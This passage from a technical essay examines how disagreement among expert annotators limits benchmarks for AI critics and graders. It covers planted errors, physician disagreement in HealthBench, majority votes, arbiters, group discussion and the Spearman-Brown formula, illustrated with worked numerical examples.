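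Dropping attempts on which all annotators disagree can raise measured agreement substantially. Suppose three annotators label 100 attempts. All three agree on 60, two agree on 20, and all three differ on the last 20. On average, a pair of annotators agrees 67% of the time. Dropping the last 20 attempts raises this to 83%, even though the labels are the same. In *TRAJDEBUG*, the annotators also saw steps suggested by language models and details of how the attempt had failed, which the critics under test did not see, so a high kappa may partly reflect shared hints.

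Other benchmarks have quality checks but no published measure of expert agreement. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long solutions that annotators divided among themselves and checked section by section. Each solution had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people made spot checks. The team gave some solutions to more than one group to calculate how consistent the groups were. It required revisions when consistency was too low, but did not publish the result.

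When DeltaBench came out, the best critic was GPT-4 Turbo, with an F1 of 40.8%. He et al. concluded that models had very limited ability to find errors in long reasoning. That was probably true at the time, but without an agreement figure, we can't tell how well a second team of experts would have scored against the same labels. If they would have reached 60%, the model was much closer to expert performance than it appears from its score alone.

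Some newer benchmarks use AI systems to write the reference labels and experts to check them. For *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), experts separately annotated the same 100 records of AI agents at work. Agreement between the two sets of error annotations was 76.3% under a relaxed matching rule and 52.4% under the benchmark's other rule. The choice of matching rule can change the result by more than most critics differ from each other.

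### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid some of this disagreement by planting errors themselves, so that they know what and where each error is without asking experts to find it. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used this method to train and test CriticGPT. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to keep only bugs that the critic missed at least once in three tries.

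The same contractors then compared critiques of the altered code. When two contractors rated the same critiques using a description of the planted bug, they agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned that bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained nitpicks or reported a nonexistent problem. They often disagreed about which critique was better when the code was ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT output with no reference bug.

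Agreement may be higher because planted bugs are clearer than natural ones, or mainly because the written description tells everyone what to look for. McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs that an earlier rater had described, and found that raters agreed more whenever they had a reference description. This suggests that the description matters a lot, so natural errors with good descriptions could offer much of the same benefit.

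Planting errors does not always raise agreement. Annotators for *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) looked for gaps in research proposals that would prevent someone from carrying out the research. When they sorted the gaps into detailed categories, kappa was 0.92 for natural gaps and 0.85 for planted ones. These figures cover only a subset that people reviewed by hand, but they show that experts can agree closely on natural gaps when the categories are well defined.

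The main weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble the ones models make. The bugs planted for CriticGPT were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to spot. McAleese and colleagues found that the version of the critic trained only by reinforcement learning tended not to report kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic can therefore improve on a test of planted errors while getting worse at finding some natural ones.

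Choosing errors that a particular model misses creates a different bias. For half of their Python programs, Recchia and colleagues used planted bugs that GPT-4 had missed. This makes the test harder, especially for GPT-4 and models that tend to miss the same kinds of bugs, so it is not a fair way to compare GPT-4 with an unrelated model.

People may also disagree about where a planted error is. For the graduate-level science questions, Recchia and colleagues asked experts to write flawed solutions with an unambiguous first error. A language model that had the correct solution for comparison still disagreed with the experts about the first error 26% of the time. A misleading statement may come a step or two before the outright false one, and readers can differ on which is the error.

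A text with a planted error may also contain errors that nobody planted. For the theorem problems, the researchers started with 187 expert-written solutions and kept 95. They rejected the others for reasons that included mistakes in the original solution and the model failing to insert a reasonable error.

Natural text that a rater has approved has the same problem. When McAleese and colleagues had a second contractor re-rate ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", the second contractor gave 6% of them a poor rating. In another test, contractors saw "flawless" answers along with CriticGPT's comments reporting a problem, and in 24% of cases they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The two figures are not directly comparable, because CriticGPT had picked out the more doubtful answers and its comments may have swayed some contractors. Even the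 6% is enough to lower a careful critic's measured precision.

### Asking experts to judge the critic's comments

Planted errors are most useful for measuring recall. To measure precision, researchers can skip the reference annotations and have experts judge each of the critic's comments. In *Counsel* (2026), three data scientists with more than ten years' experience each sorted an AI judge's comments into three groups: right about both the place and the reason, right about the place but with a poor explanation, or wrong to flag anything there. This method assesses location separately from explanation and credits a critic for finding real flaws that nobody had annotated, but it cannot show which flaws the critic missed.

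Experts still have to agree on whether a criticism is right. The best evidence on whether they do comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI systems. Each scientist judged criticisms of papers in their own field, deciding whether the problem was real, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

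Two scientists rated 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28. The figures differ so much because the scientists accepted most of the criticisms. If both rejected criticisms at about the same rate, these numbers imply that each rejected about 11%. On that assumption, when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time. A critic's false alarms are the criticisms that experts reject, so a single expert's rejections would be a poor guide to which criticisms were really wrong.

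The scientists agreed even less about how significant the criticisms were, giving the same rating to 59.9% of them (kappa 0.31). This fits the clinical evidence that experts agree more easily on what is true than on how much it matters.

Comparing a critic's comments with one human reviewer's list would be a poor test of the critic. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer of the same paper raised only 25.8% of the first reviewer's points, and that a single AI reviewer raised 27.1%. If they were scored by recall against the first review, both would appear to have missed about three-quarters of the problems. Much of that gap probably arises because reviewers choose which faults to mention and do not try to list them all. Low recall on open-ended work like this means little unless researchers also report a second expert's recall.

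## Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes one of the largest public sets of repeated expert judgments of AI answers. Each physician read a conversation about health and an AI system's reply, then decided whether the reply met a written criterion. For example, a reply fails one criterion if it asks the user for more information. This task is narrower than open-ended error annotation because the criterion specifies what to look for and physicians don't have to mark where the problem is.

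*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Most cases (94.1%) have judgments from exactly two physicians, and the rest from three to five. The physicians answered "met" 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

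### How often physicians agreed that a reply failed

If exactly two physicians had judged every case, these rates would mean that out of every 1,000 cases, both said "met" in about 658, both said "not met" in about 117, and they disagreed in 225. When one physician said a reply did not meet a criterion, the other would have agreed only about 51% of the time. Kappa would be about 0.36.

The physicians' raw agreement of 77.5% is close to the 79.9% for the two clinicians who checked surgical arguments in FindTheFlaws. Those clinicians had higher positive agreement, at 71%, mostly because they flagged more often. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the HealthBench conversations for Japan. Pairs of physicians there agreed on 75.6% of judgments, slightly less than in the original, but kappa was higher, at 0.51, because the two verdicts were about equally common.

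The original labels cover only 34 general criteria. The full benchmark has 48,562, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), and physicians wrote most of them for individual conversations. Some of these are faulty. Hisada and colleagues found a conversation about postpartum depression in which a reply could gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice about changing antidepressant doses. Another criterion reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." The 22.5% rate therefore may not hold for the rest of the benchmark.

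### Scoring model graders against the physicians

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to decide which criteria a reply meets. OpenAI checked this grader against the physicians' labels using *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes the method as comparing the grader's verdict with each physician's label, and each physician's label with those of the others who judged the same case. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for the physicians.

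Raw agreement with physicians would be a poor way to score graders. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested five model graders on 6,853 of the physician-labelled cases. Where the physicians agreed with one another, always answering "met" would have matched them 85.2% of the time. GPT-5 matched them only 71.8% of the time, although it caught 82% of the failures.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's 0.709 mostly reflects the physicians' disagreement, which "mechanically" caps the score. There is a cap, because any verdict on a split case contradicts one of the two physicians. But the cap is much higher than 0.709. The table compares the published scores with three calculated from the physicians' overall rates, again treating every case as having two physicians:

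| Verdicts scored against the physicians' labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|
| Always "met" (calculated) | 0.44 |
| Another physician | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 |
| A grader that made no mistakes (calculated) | 0.75–0.80 |
| The highest score any verdicts could get (calculated) | 0.86 |

The 0.75–0.80 figure depends on the physicians being equally accurate and making independent mistakes, and it would be lower if they tend to make the same ones. The 0.86 figure doesn't depend on this. A grader would reach it by matching the physicians whenever they agreed and answering "not met" whenever they split. If it answered "met" on every split case instead, it would still score 0.80. GPT-4.1 must therefore have contradicted the physicians on many cases where they agreed. Ren found this directly for the five other graders. The best of them matched 88.7% of the physicians' shared verdicts, but it passed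 more than half of the replies the physicians had failed.

A score equal to the physicians' means that replacing one physician with GPT-4.1 would not have reduced agreement on these cases. The model may still be worse than a physician at medical judgment, because a model that consistently gives the most common verdict can score higher than a physician without knowing more medicine.

The result also depends on the cases. Hisada and colleagues found that model graders scored 0.667–0.674 on 52 conversations that overlap with the original labels, below the physicians' 0.728. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best commercial model for each task reached the level of agreement between physicians on three of five clinical tasks.

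Some comparisons between model graders and physicians use a method that favours the models. In the Japanese version of HealthBench, all nine model graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the final labels, which were set after disagreements were settled. The physicians scored 0.756, but they were compared only with each other. Against the final labels, the two sets of physician verdicts scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader. These two scores are somewhat inflated because the physicians' own verdicts helped determine the labels, but they are a more relevant comparison than 0.756.

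Two graders can also agree with physicians about equally well but produce different benchmark results. In *MeditronFO*, the grader Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 for agreement with physicians, close to GPT-4.1's score. Yet it gave the model gpt-oss-120b 34.4% on HealthBench's hard subset, while OpenAI had reported 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The researchers attribute the gap to the graders, although the two tests used separately generated replies.

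### Dividing up the variation in labels

OpenAI's researchers listed many possible reasons for the physicians' disagreement, including ambiguous criteria and differences in specialty and tolerance of risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much each contributes. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and used a statistical model to divide the variance of the labels into three parts:

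| Source | Share of label variance |
|---|---:|
| Which physician gave the label | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else (the *residual*) | 81.8% |

The physician's share measures general leniency, and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in how often physicians answer "met" on comparable cases. If every physician were equally lenient, the disagreement rate would fall only from 22.5% to about 21.6%. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate fell by 0.06 points. Two physicians can fail the same number of replies and still disagree about which ones, just as experts A and B each flagged 200 sentences but disagreed on 140.

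The criterion's share mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others. The criterion explains much less of the variance in whether two physicians disagree, only 3.6–6.9%.

The 15.8% may also include physicians' personal readings of a criterion. When the researchers added a separate term for these readings, half of the criterion's share moved to that term and the residual did not change. Personal readings may matter a good deal, or the model may have been unable to separate the two terms and split the variance between them.

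The residual combines three sources of variation: differences in whether replies meet a criterion, physicians' lasting disagreements about particular replies, and verdicts that a physician would not repeat. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as the last two. But their model has no term for the individual case, so the residual also includes differences between replies, even when every physician recognises them.

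The agreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the residual variance reflects agreement between physicians. When two raters are interchangeable, kappa is also the share of label variance that they have in common, which here is about 36%. The criterion can account for at most 16 points of that, so the other 20 or so must come from differences between replies or conversations that both physicians noticed. Those 20 points are about a quarter of the residual, which leaves roughly 62% of the total variance for differences of opinion and slips.

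### Missing information and medical uncertainty

For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether there was uncertainty and what kind. *Reducible* uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous wording. *Irreducible* uncertainty means that medicine itself has no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases from 711 conversations:

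| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Suppose the question about back pain had not mentioned that the woman weighs 41 kg. One physician might fail the reply for giving a dose without asking about her weight, while another might accept the standard adult dose. If physicians had all the facts but no good evidence on which treatment works best, they could still agree that a reply should say the evidence is lacking. This may be why irreducible uncertainty made no measurable difference to physician disagreement.

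The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, and the researchers take this as a sign that better-written conversations would leave most disagreement in place. But the share of variance is a poor measure of practical importance here. Physicians agreed on 72% of cases even when the uncertainty was reducible, so the type of uncertainty does little to predict whether they will disagree on a particular case. Yet if the disagreement rate for cases with reducible uncertainty fell to that of the others, total disagreements would drop by nearly a third.

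That estimate assumes the missing information caused the extra disagreement. The published comparison doesn't adjust for which criterion physicians were applying, and they may have applied different criteria to vague questions than to clear ones. Criteria about seeking more context had the highest disagreement rate of any group (30.0%, compared with 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty). Some of the apparent effect of missing information could arise because those criteria are harder to apply.

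### Lasting differences of view and momentary slips

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the ceiling on agreement is "largely structural". They tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on, using features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. The best model using these features scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance. Medical specialty also helped little, although the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

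Disagreement that is hard to predict may still be easy to reduce. Two very different explanations fit the 22.5% rate:

| Explanation | Disagreement between two physicians | Same physician changes verdict on a second grading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physicians hold different, stable views on 22.5% of cases | 22.5% | 0% |
| Physicians share the same view but each slips at random on 13% of cases | 22.5% | 22.5% |

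The researchers found disagreement hard to predict, as it would be if it came from slips. Averaging several verdicts would remove most of the effect of slips, but it would not resolve a stable difference of opinion. Data for the last column could distinguish the two explanations, but no physician graded the same case twice. The few cases graded by three or more physicians don't help, because each physician voted only once and stable differences of opinion could produce the same pattern of votes as slips.

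Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this limitation and suggest that slips could make up 20–40% of the residual. They cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. Atypia was the category on which breast pathologists agreed least, so that study is weak evidence about HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas's data support the claim that the causes of disagreement are hard to identify from the text, but not the claim that most disagreement is unavoidable.

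A later experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows that a judge can reason correctly and still record the wrong verdict. Han and Kim gave AI judges a reply consisting only of follow-up questions and asked whether it met the criterion that forbids them. Two judges answered "met", one of them after correctly explaining that the reply broke the rule. The criterion requires the judge to answer "yes, fail" to two questions before converting the result to "met" or "not met". A physician could plausibly make the same mistake, which would look like a difference of medical opinion in HealthBench's data.

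Han and Kim also tested whether clearer criteria would help by having a model rewrite the 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria on which five AI judges disagreed most. Agreement among the judges did not increase, and their macro F1 against the physicians' majority verdict fell from 0.681 to 0.659, a drop that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is weak evidence that physicians' disagreement is unavoidable. The rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test cases, the researchers excluded cases on which the physicians had tied, and no physician graded anything using the new wording. A better test would have the same physicians grade a set of cases twice, several weeks apart. For the second grading, the researchers would add the missing details or clearer wording to a random half of the cases. Verdicts that changed in the unaltered half would show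 how often physicians make accidental errors, and comparing disagreement rates between the two halves would show how much the additions reduce disagreement.

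## Protocols for resolving disagreement between annotators

Most benchmarks need a single reference label for each item. *Adjudication* is any procedure that produces that label from conflicting annotations. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three common procedures. Three or more experts can work independently and let the majority decide, a senior expert can settle disputes between two others, or a group can discuss each disagreement until everyone accepts the same answer. Researchers can also skip adjudication and publish how many experts chose each label.

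### What a majority vote gains

Suppose a third expert joins A and B in reading the 1,000 sentences, 200 of which are flawed. Each expert has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least two of them flag a flawed sentence is

$$0.80^3 + 3 \times 0.80^2 \times 0.20 = 0.896$$

The probability that at least two wrongly flag a sound sentence is only 0.7%. The majority therefore flags about 179 real flaws and 6 sound sentences, while one expert flags 160 and 40. The table shows what a perfect critic would score under different rules for combining the votes:

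| Rule for calling a sentence flawed | Real flaws labelled | Sound sentences labelled | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One expert flags it | 160 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Any of three experts flags it | 198 | 114 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| At least two of three flag it | 179 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| All three flag it | 102 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

A perfect critic's F1 is 0.80 when scored against one expert's annotations and 0.93 when scored against the majority vote of three experts. With a majority vote of five, it would be 0.97. The other two ways of combining three experts' annotations are worse than using a single expert.

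Voting helps even more when flaws are rare, because it removes most of the experts' false alarms. If only 20 of the 1,000 sentences were flawed, the perfect critic's measured recall would be 0.25 against one expert and 0.72 against the majority vote of three.

Voting helps less when experts share mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 200 flaws are so subtle that every expert misses them, and 20 sound sentences look wrong to every expert. Each expert also makes enough independent mistakes to keep the same overall accuracy as before. Scored against the majority vote of three experts, the perfect critic then gets an F1 of 0.88 instead of 0.93, and adding more experts cannot raise it above 0.90. If the experts made exactly the same mistakes, voting would not help at all.

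A vote can also fail to produce a majority when there are more than two possible answers. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three consultants graded 1,001 eyes on a five-step scale, and the researchers discarded any eye that got three different grades. ProcessBench discarded many annotated solutions for a similar reason. A yes-or-no vote on whether an answer contains a flaw avoids this problem if the number of experts is odd.

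### Sending disputes to an arbiter

A majority vote spends most of its third expert's time on sentences where the first two already agree. A and B disagree on only 140 of the 1,000, and a third expert who reads just those 140 produces exactly the same labels as a majority vote of all three. A more accurate arbiter does better still:

| Protocol | Sentence readings | Perfect critic's F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
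| One expert | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Majority of three | 3,000 | 0.93 |
| Two experts, with an equally accurate arbiter for disputes | 2,140 | 0.93 |
| Two experts, with an arbiter who is always right | 2,140 | 0.97 |
| Majority of five | 5,000 | 0.97 |

Even the arbiter who is always right leaves 10 wrong labels, because A and B both miss 8 flaws and both wrongly flag 2 sound sentences. The table also assumes, generously, that the arbiter finds disputed sentences no harder than others and isn't influenced by knowing they are disputed.

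Researchers vary in what they send to the arbiter. For *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a consultant with at least 14 years' experience decided whenever three graders did not all agree. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research reports, two annotators separately judged whether a report satisfied a written criterion, and a third settled disagreements by rereading the relevant passages. Before any adjudication, the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.84 across 3,695 judgments.

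The most senior or best-informed annotator is not always the most accurate. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), hired annotators and an internal team each labelled the whole benchmark, and the researchers rechecked every disagreement against the evidence. They then scored each group against the final labels by the average of sensitivity and specificity. The hired annotators scored 95.4% on research reports and 94.8% on coding tasks, and the internal team scored 93.6% and 86.2%. Using the internal team's verdict in every dispute would have made the coding labels noticeably worse by this standard.

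Such figures slightly overstate both groups' accuracy, because any mistake the groups share becomes part of the final labels. Expert A's true average of sensitivity and specificity is 0.875, but it would be measured as 0.89 against labels from A, B and an arbiter who is always right.

Annotating this benchmark took about 500 hours of skilled work, which the researchers value at $24,500. At that price, limiting the third reading to disputed cases saves a substantial amount of money.

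### Three retina specialists discussing their disagreements

Krause and colleagues tested what discussion adds to a vote. Three retina specialists graded a test set of 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes) on a five-step scale from none to the most advanced form. They first worked independently, then reviewed every image they had disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus.

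Individually, the specialists had identified only 74.4% to 82.1% of the cases that the group finally graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote on their original grades would have identified 88.1%. Each specialist had a specificity of 99%, so false alarms were rare.

If the specialists had missed cases independently of one another, their majority would have found 87% to 89% of cases, and it found almost exactly that share. But this is weak evidence that they rarely missed the same cases, because the group discussed only images they disagreed on. A case that all three missed would have entered the standard as mild or healthy.

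As a group, the specialists also helped define the standard that Krause and colleagues used to measure each of them. The official definitions left grey areas, such as whether an image with many haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. During their discussions, the specialists agreed on more precise definitions, which resolved many of their disagreements. Some of the grades counted as misses may therefore have been reasonable under a looser reading of the scale. The specialists said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than clinicians usually do.

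Discussion uncovered some plain mistakes. Specks of dust and marks on the lens looked like disease, and because they appeared in many images from the same camera, they caused the same disagreement repeatedly. Some specialists had also used the wrong distance when deciding whether deposits near the centre of the retina required a referral. A vote would have hidden the fact that they were following a different rule from their colleagues.

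The choice of standard affected how much the AI system appeared to improve. The researchers measured its accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they gave the system sharper images, its AUC for detecting any retinopathy rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus grades, but by only about 1% against the majority grades. A benchmark with cruder labels could also hide a real improvement in a critic. However, the researchers had tuned the system on other images graded by the same consensus procedure, which may have favoured the consensus grades.

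### Whether a different group would reach the same answer

A group can reach consensus without getting closer to what other experts would say. One experiment measured both agreement within a group and agreement with other experts. Thirteen physicians made 741 reviews of 95 hospital records of patients who had suffered serious events such as kidney failure. Working alone, they first rated how far medical care had caused the event and how good the care had been. They then discussed their differences in pairs and rated the records again.

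The table gives the reliability of the ratings. A value of 1 would mean that all of the variation in ratings came from differences between the records, and a value of 0 would mean that none of it did.

| Question | Physicians compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Did care cause the event? | Same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| | Different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care? | Same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
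| | Different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion made the physicians in each pair agree much more with each other but barely increased agreement between pairs. Even before discussing a record, paired physicians agreed more than unpaired ones, probably because they had picked up each other's standards while working together. A benchmark that reports only its annotators' agreement after discussion could therefore look far more reliable than it is.

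Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, cite several studies of scientific reviewing in which discussing a submission raised agreement within groups but did not improve agreement between groups, and often reduced it. One possible reason is that people follow whoever speaks first. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at a machine learning conference in 2020, using 1,544 borderline papers. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer for the rest. They found no evidence that this choice affected which papers the conference accepted.

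The result is evidence against one explanation, but it does not show that discussion is free of social pressure. The reviewers wrote their comments online and did not know one another's names, while annotators in a meeting can see who is senior. Reviewers could also ignore the request to speak first.

The case for discussion is stronger when disagreements come from misreading. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, average agreement among people classifying research papers rose from 45% to 88% after they talked. The researchers attribute the rise to corrected mistakes and misunderstandings, and say that genuine disagreements remained. Their explanation is plausible, since a colleague can point to a sentence that somebody overlooked. But the 88% was measured among people who had talked to one another, so it doesn't show that a new group would have given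 the same answers.

Discussion can also favour the harshest member of a group. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers rated the strength of published studies and then agreed on a rating. Their consensus matched the lowest of the three original ratings in 21 of 27 cases and was one step above it in the other 6. The researchers conclude that discussion helps reviewers identify problems. A reviewer who names a specific fault may also be more persuasive than one who says there is none.

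If three experts discuss every flag and keep only the correct ones, they could identify 198 of the 200 flaws. If they instead accept every objection, they will also label 114 sound sentences as flawed, and the perfect critic's F1 will be 0.77, lower than with a single expert.

The strongest evidence for resolving disagreements through discussion comes from Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*. They had five separate panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 images and resolve their disagreements. One panel met in person. The other four worked remotely, with each specialist reviewing a disputed image in turn until they agreed. The remote panels' final grades agreed with the in-person panel's, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.96.

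These kappas measure agreement between groups, which the hospital record experiment failed to produce. They are weighted, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Retina specialists also agree well to begin with. In the study by Krause and colleagues, individual specialists had weighted kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 with their group's final grades. The specialists were applying an established scale to visible features, while the physicians reviewing hospital records were judging the quality of care.

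Two of the remote panels used a form that asked about specific features of the image as well as the overall grade. They needed fewer rounds to reach agreement than the other two remote panels, and their labels were about as consistent with the in-person panel's. Annotators of an AI answer could use a similar form to record, for example, the patient's weight, the recommended dose and the maximum safe dose before deciding whether the answer is dangerous. A colleague who disagreed could then see where their reasoning diverged.

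### How many reviewers a reliable label needs

When individual judgments are unreliable, averaging more of them helps. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of $k$ reviewers when a single reviewer has reliability $r$:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target, researchers need at least $4(1-r)/r$ reviewers. The table applies this to several kinds of judgment:

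| Judgment | Reliability of one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts A and B flagging sentences | 0.56 | 4 |
| Whether care caused an event | 0.36 | 8 |
| HealthBench criteria | 0.36 | 8 |
| Grant proposals | 0.19–0.23 | 14–18 |
| Overall quality of care | 0.14 | 25 |

The values for the invented experts and for HealthBench are kappas, which mean the same thing here if the raters are interchangeable. The grant figures come from *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, which also cites two studies that found higher agreement. Most HealthBench cases have only two physicians, so the average of their ratings has a reliability of about 0.53.

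The same approach shows whether discussion can replace extra reviewers. After discussion, physicians in the same pair had a reliability of 0.71 on whether care caused the event, and physicians in different pairs had 0.40. The average rating of a pair then has a reliability of

$$\frac{0.40}{(1 + 0.71)/2} \approx 0.47$$

Reaching 0.8 would take five such pairs, or ten physicians, compared with eight physicians who did not confer. For overall quality of care, it would take 15 pairs, or 30 physicians, compared with 25 who did not confer. These estimates come from only 95 records, so the small differences may be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that discussion reduces the number of reviewers needed for this kind of question.

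Discussion may not change many decisions either. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

The formula measures consistency, not accuracy, so a highly reliable average can still be wrong.

Few benchmark builders can afford 25 experts per item. Adding items would make a critic's average score more precise, but it would not raise the score ceiling. A cheaper solution is to replace a broad question such as "Is this answer good enough?" with narrower ones that experts agree on more.

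### Publishing the votes instead of one label

Researchers who publish only a majority label throw away information about how certain it is. The table shows what the votes of three independent experts would reveal in the example:

| Experts who flagged the sentence | Sentences | Share that are really flawed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 102 | Over 99% |
| 2 | 82 | 93% |
| 1 | 128 | 15% |
| 0 | 688 | 0.2% |

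The probability that a sentence is flawed can differ from the share of experts who flag it. When one of three experts flags a sentence, it has only a 15% chance of being flawed, because sound sentences are so common that even careful experts together raise many false alarms. Latent-class models can estimate these probabilities from the individual votes.

Publishing the votes doesn't by itself improve a critic's score. A perfect critic's F1 is still 0.80 if researchers score it against each expert in turn and average the results. They could instead ask the critic for a probability and compare that with the estimated chance of a flaw.

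How best to use the experts' votes depends on why they disagree. If one of three experts was careless, the majority label is probably correct, and keeping that expert's vote in the score mostly adds noise. But on a borderline sentence, such as advice to wait two weeks before seeing a doctor, the outcome of a 2–1 vote depends mainly on which physicians took part.

Three votes are too few to reliably identify sentences that divide experts. Even if experts are evenly split on a sentence, three chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time. Anyone building a dataset to measure how divided experts are should collect many votes on a small sample of sentences and fewer on the rest.

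### Re-checking only the items where the critic and the labels differ

Researchers sometimes ask an expert to review only the cases where the critic and the annotator disagree. This corrects many mistakes, but it misses every mistake that the critic and the annotator share.

Suppose a critic finds 160 of 200 flaws and misses 40, so its true recall is 0.80. An annotator also finds 160, and an expert who is always right reviews every sentence on which the two differ. The final labels then contain every flaw that at least one of them found. The critic's reported recall depends on how many of its 40 missed flaws the annotator caught:

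| Missed flaws that the annotator caught | Flaws in the final labels | Critic's reported recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 (independent mistakes) | 192 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.89 |
| 0 (same mistakes) | 160 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the critic misses a fifth of the flaws but appears to find them all. The reviewing expert is always right but never sees the 40 sentences that contain the missed flaws.

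*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared an AI system with graders from a national screening programme in Thailand on 25,326 images. If the system and the grader disagreed and at least one of them had reported moderate or worse disease, retina specialists reviewed the image. Two specialists took turns revising their grades, and if they still disagreed after three rounds, a senior colleague decided. When the system and the grader agreed, the researchers accepted their shared grade as correct.

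They also had the specialists check a random 5% of the images on which the system and the grader agreed. The specialists confirmed 96.2% of the shared verdicts on whether the disease was moderate or worse. The researchers then estimated what the results would have been if the specialists had reviewed every image:

| | Sensitivity with shared grades accepted | Estimated sensitivity with all images reviewed |
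|---|---:|---:|
| AI system | 0.968 | 0.862 |
| Regional graders | 0.734 | 0.611 |

An error rate below 4% reduced sensitivity by more than 10 percentage points because only about one image in eight showed moderate or worse disease. Even a few missed cases among the many images that both graders had passed made up a large share of all cases. The estimates are rough because they extrapolate from about 48 errors in a sample of 1,250 images to all the others. The AI system still did much better than the graders, so the shortcut distorted their sensitivities much more than the comparison between them.

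Some reviews check only one kind of verdict. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, reviewers discussed a death with an expert only if they thought it might have been avoidable. This was meant to reduce false alarms but could not find avoidable deaths that the first reviewer had judged unavoidable. If an expert who is always right checked only A's 200 flags, the 40 false alarms would disappear and the 40 missed flaws would remain. The perfect critic's measured recall would rise to 1, but its precision would stay at 0.80.

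Benchmark builders can check a random sample of the items on which all annotators agree, as the Thai researchers did. The sample has to be fairly large when flaws are rare. If an expert finds no flaws in 300 such items, up to about 1% of the rest could still be flawed, or about 100 items in a benchmark with 10,000 of them.

### AI models as adjudicators

An AI model can settle thousands of disputes cheaply or supply extra votes. Whether this improves the labels depends on how accurate the model is on disputed items and whether it makes different mistakes from the experts and the critic.

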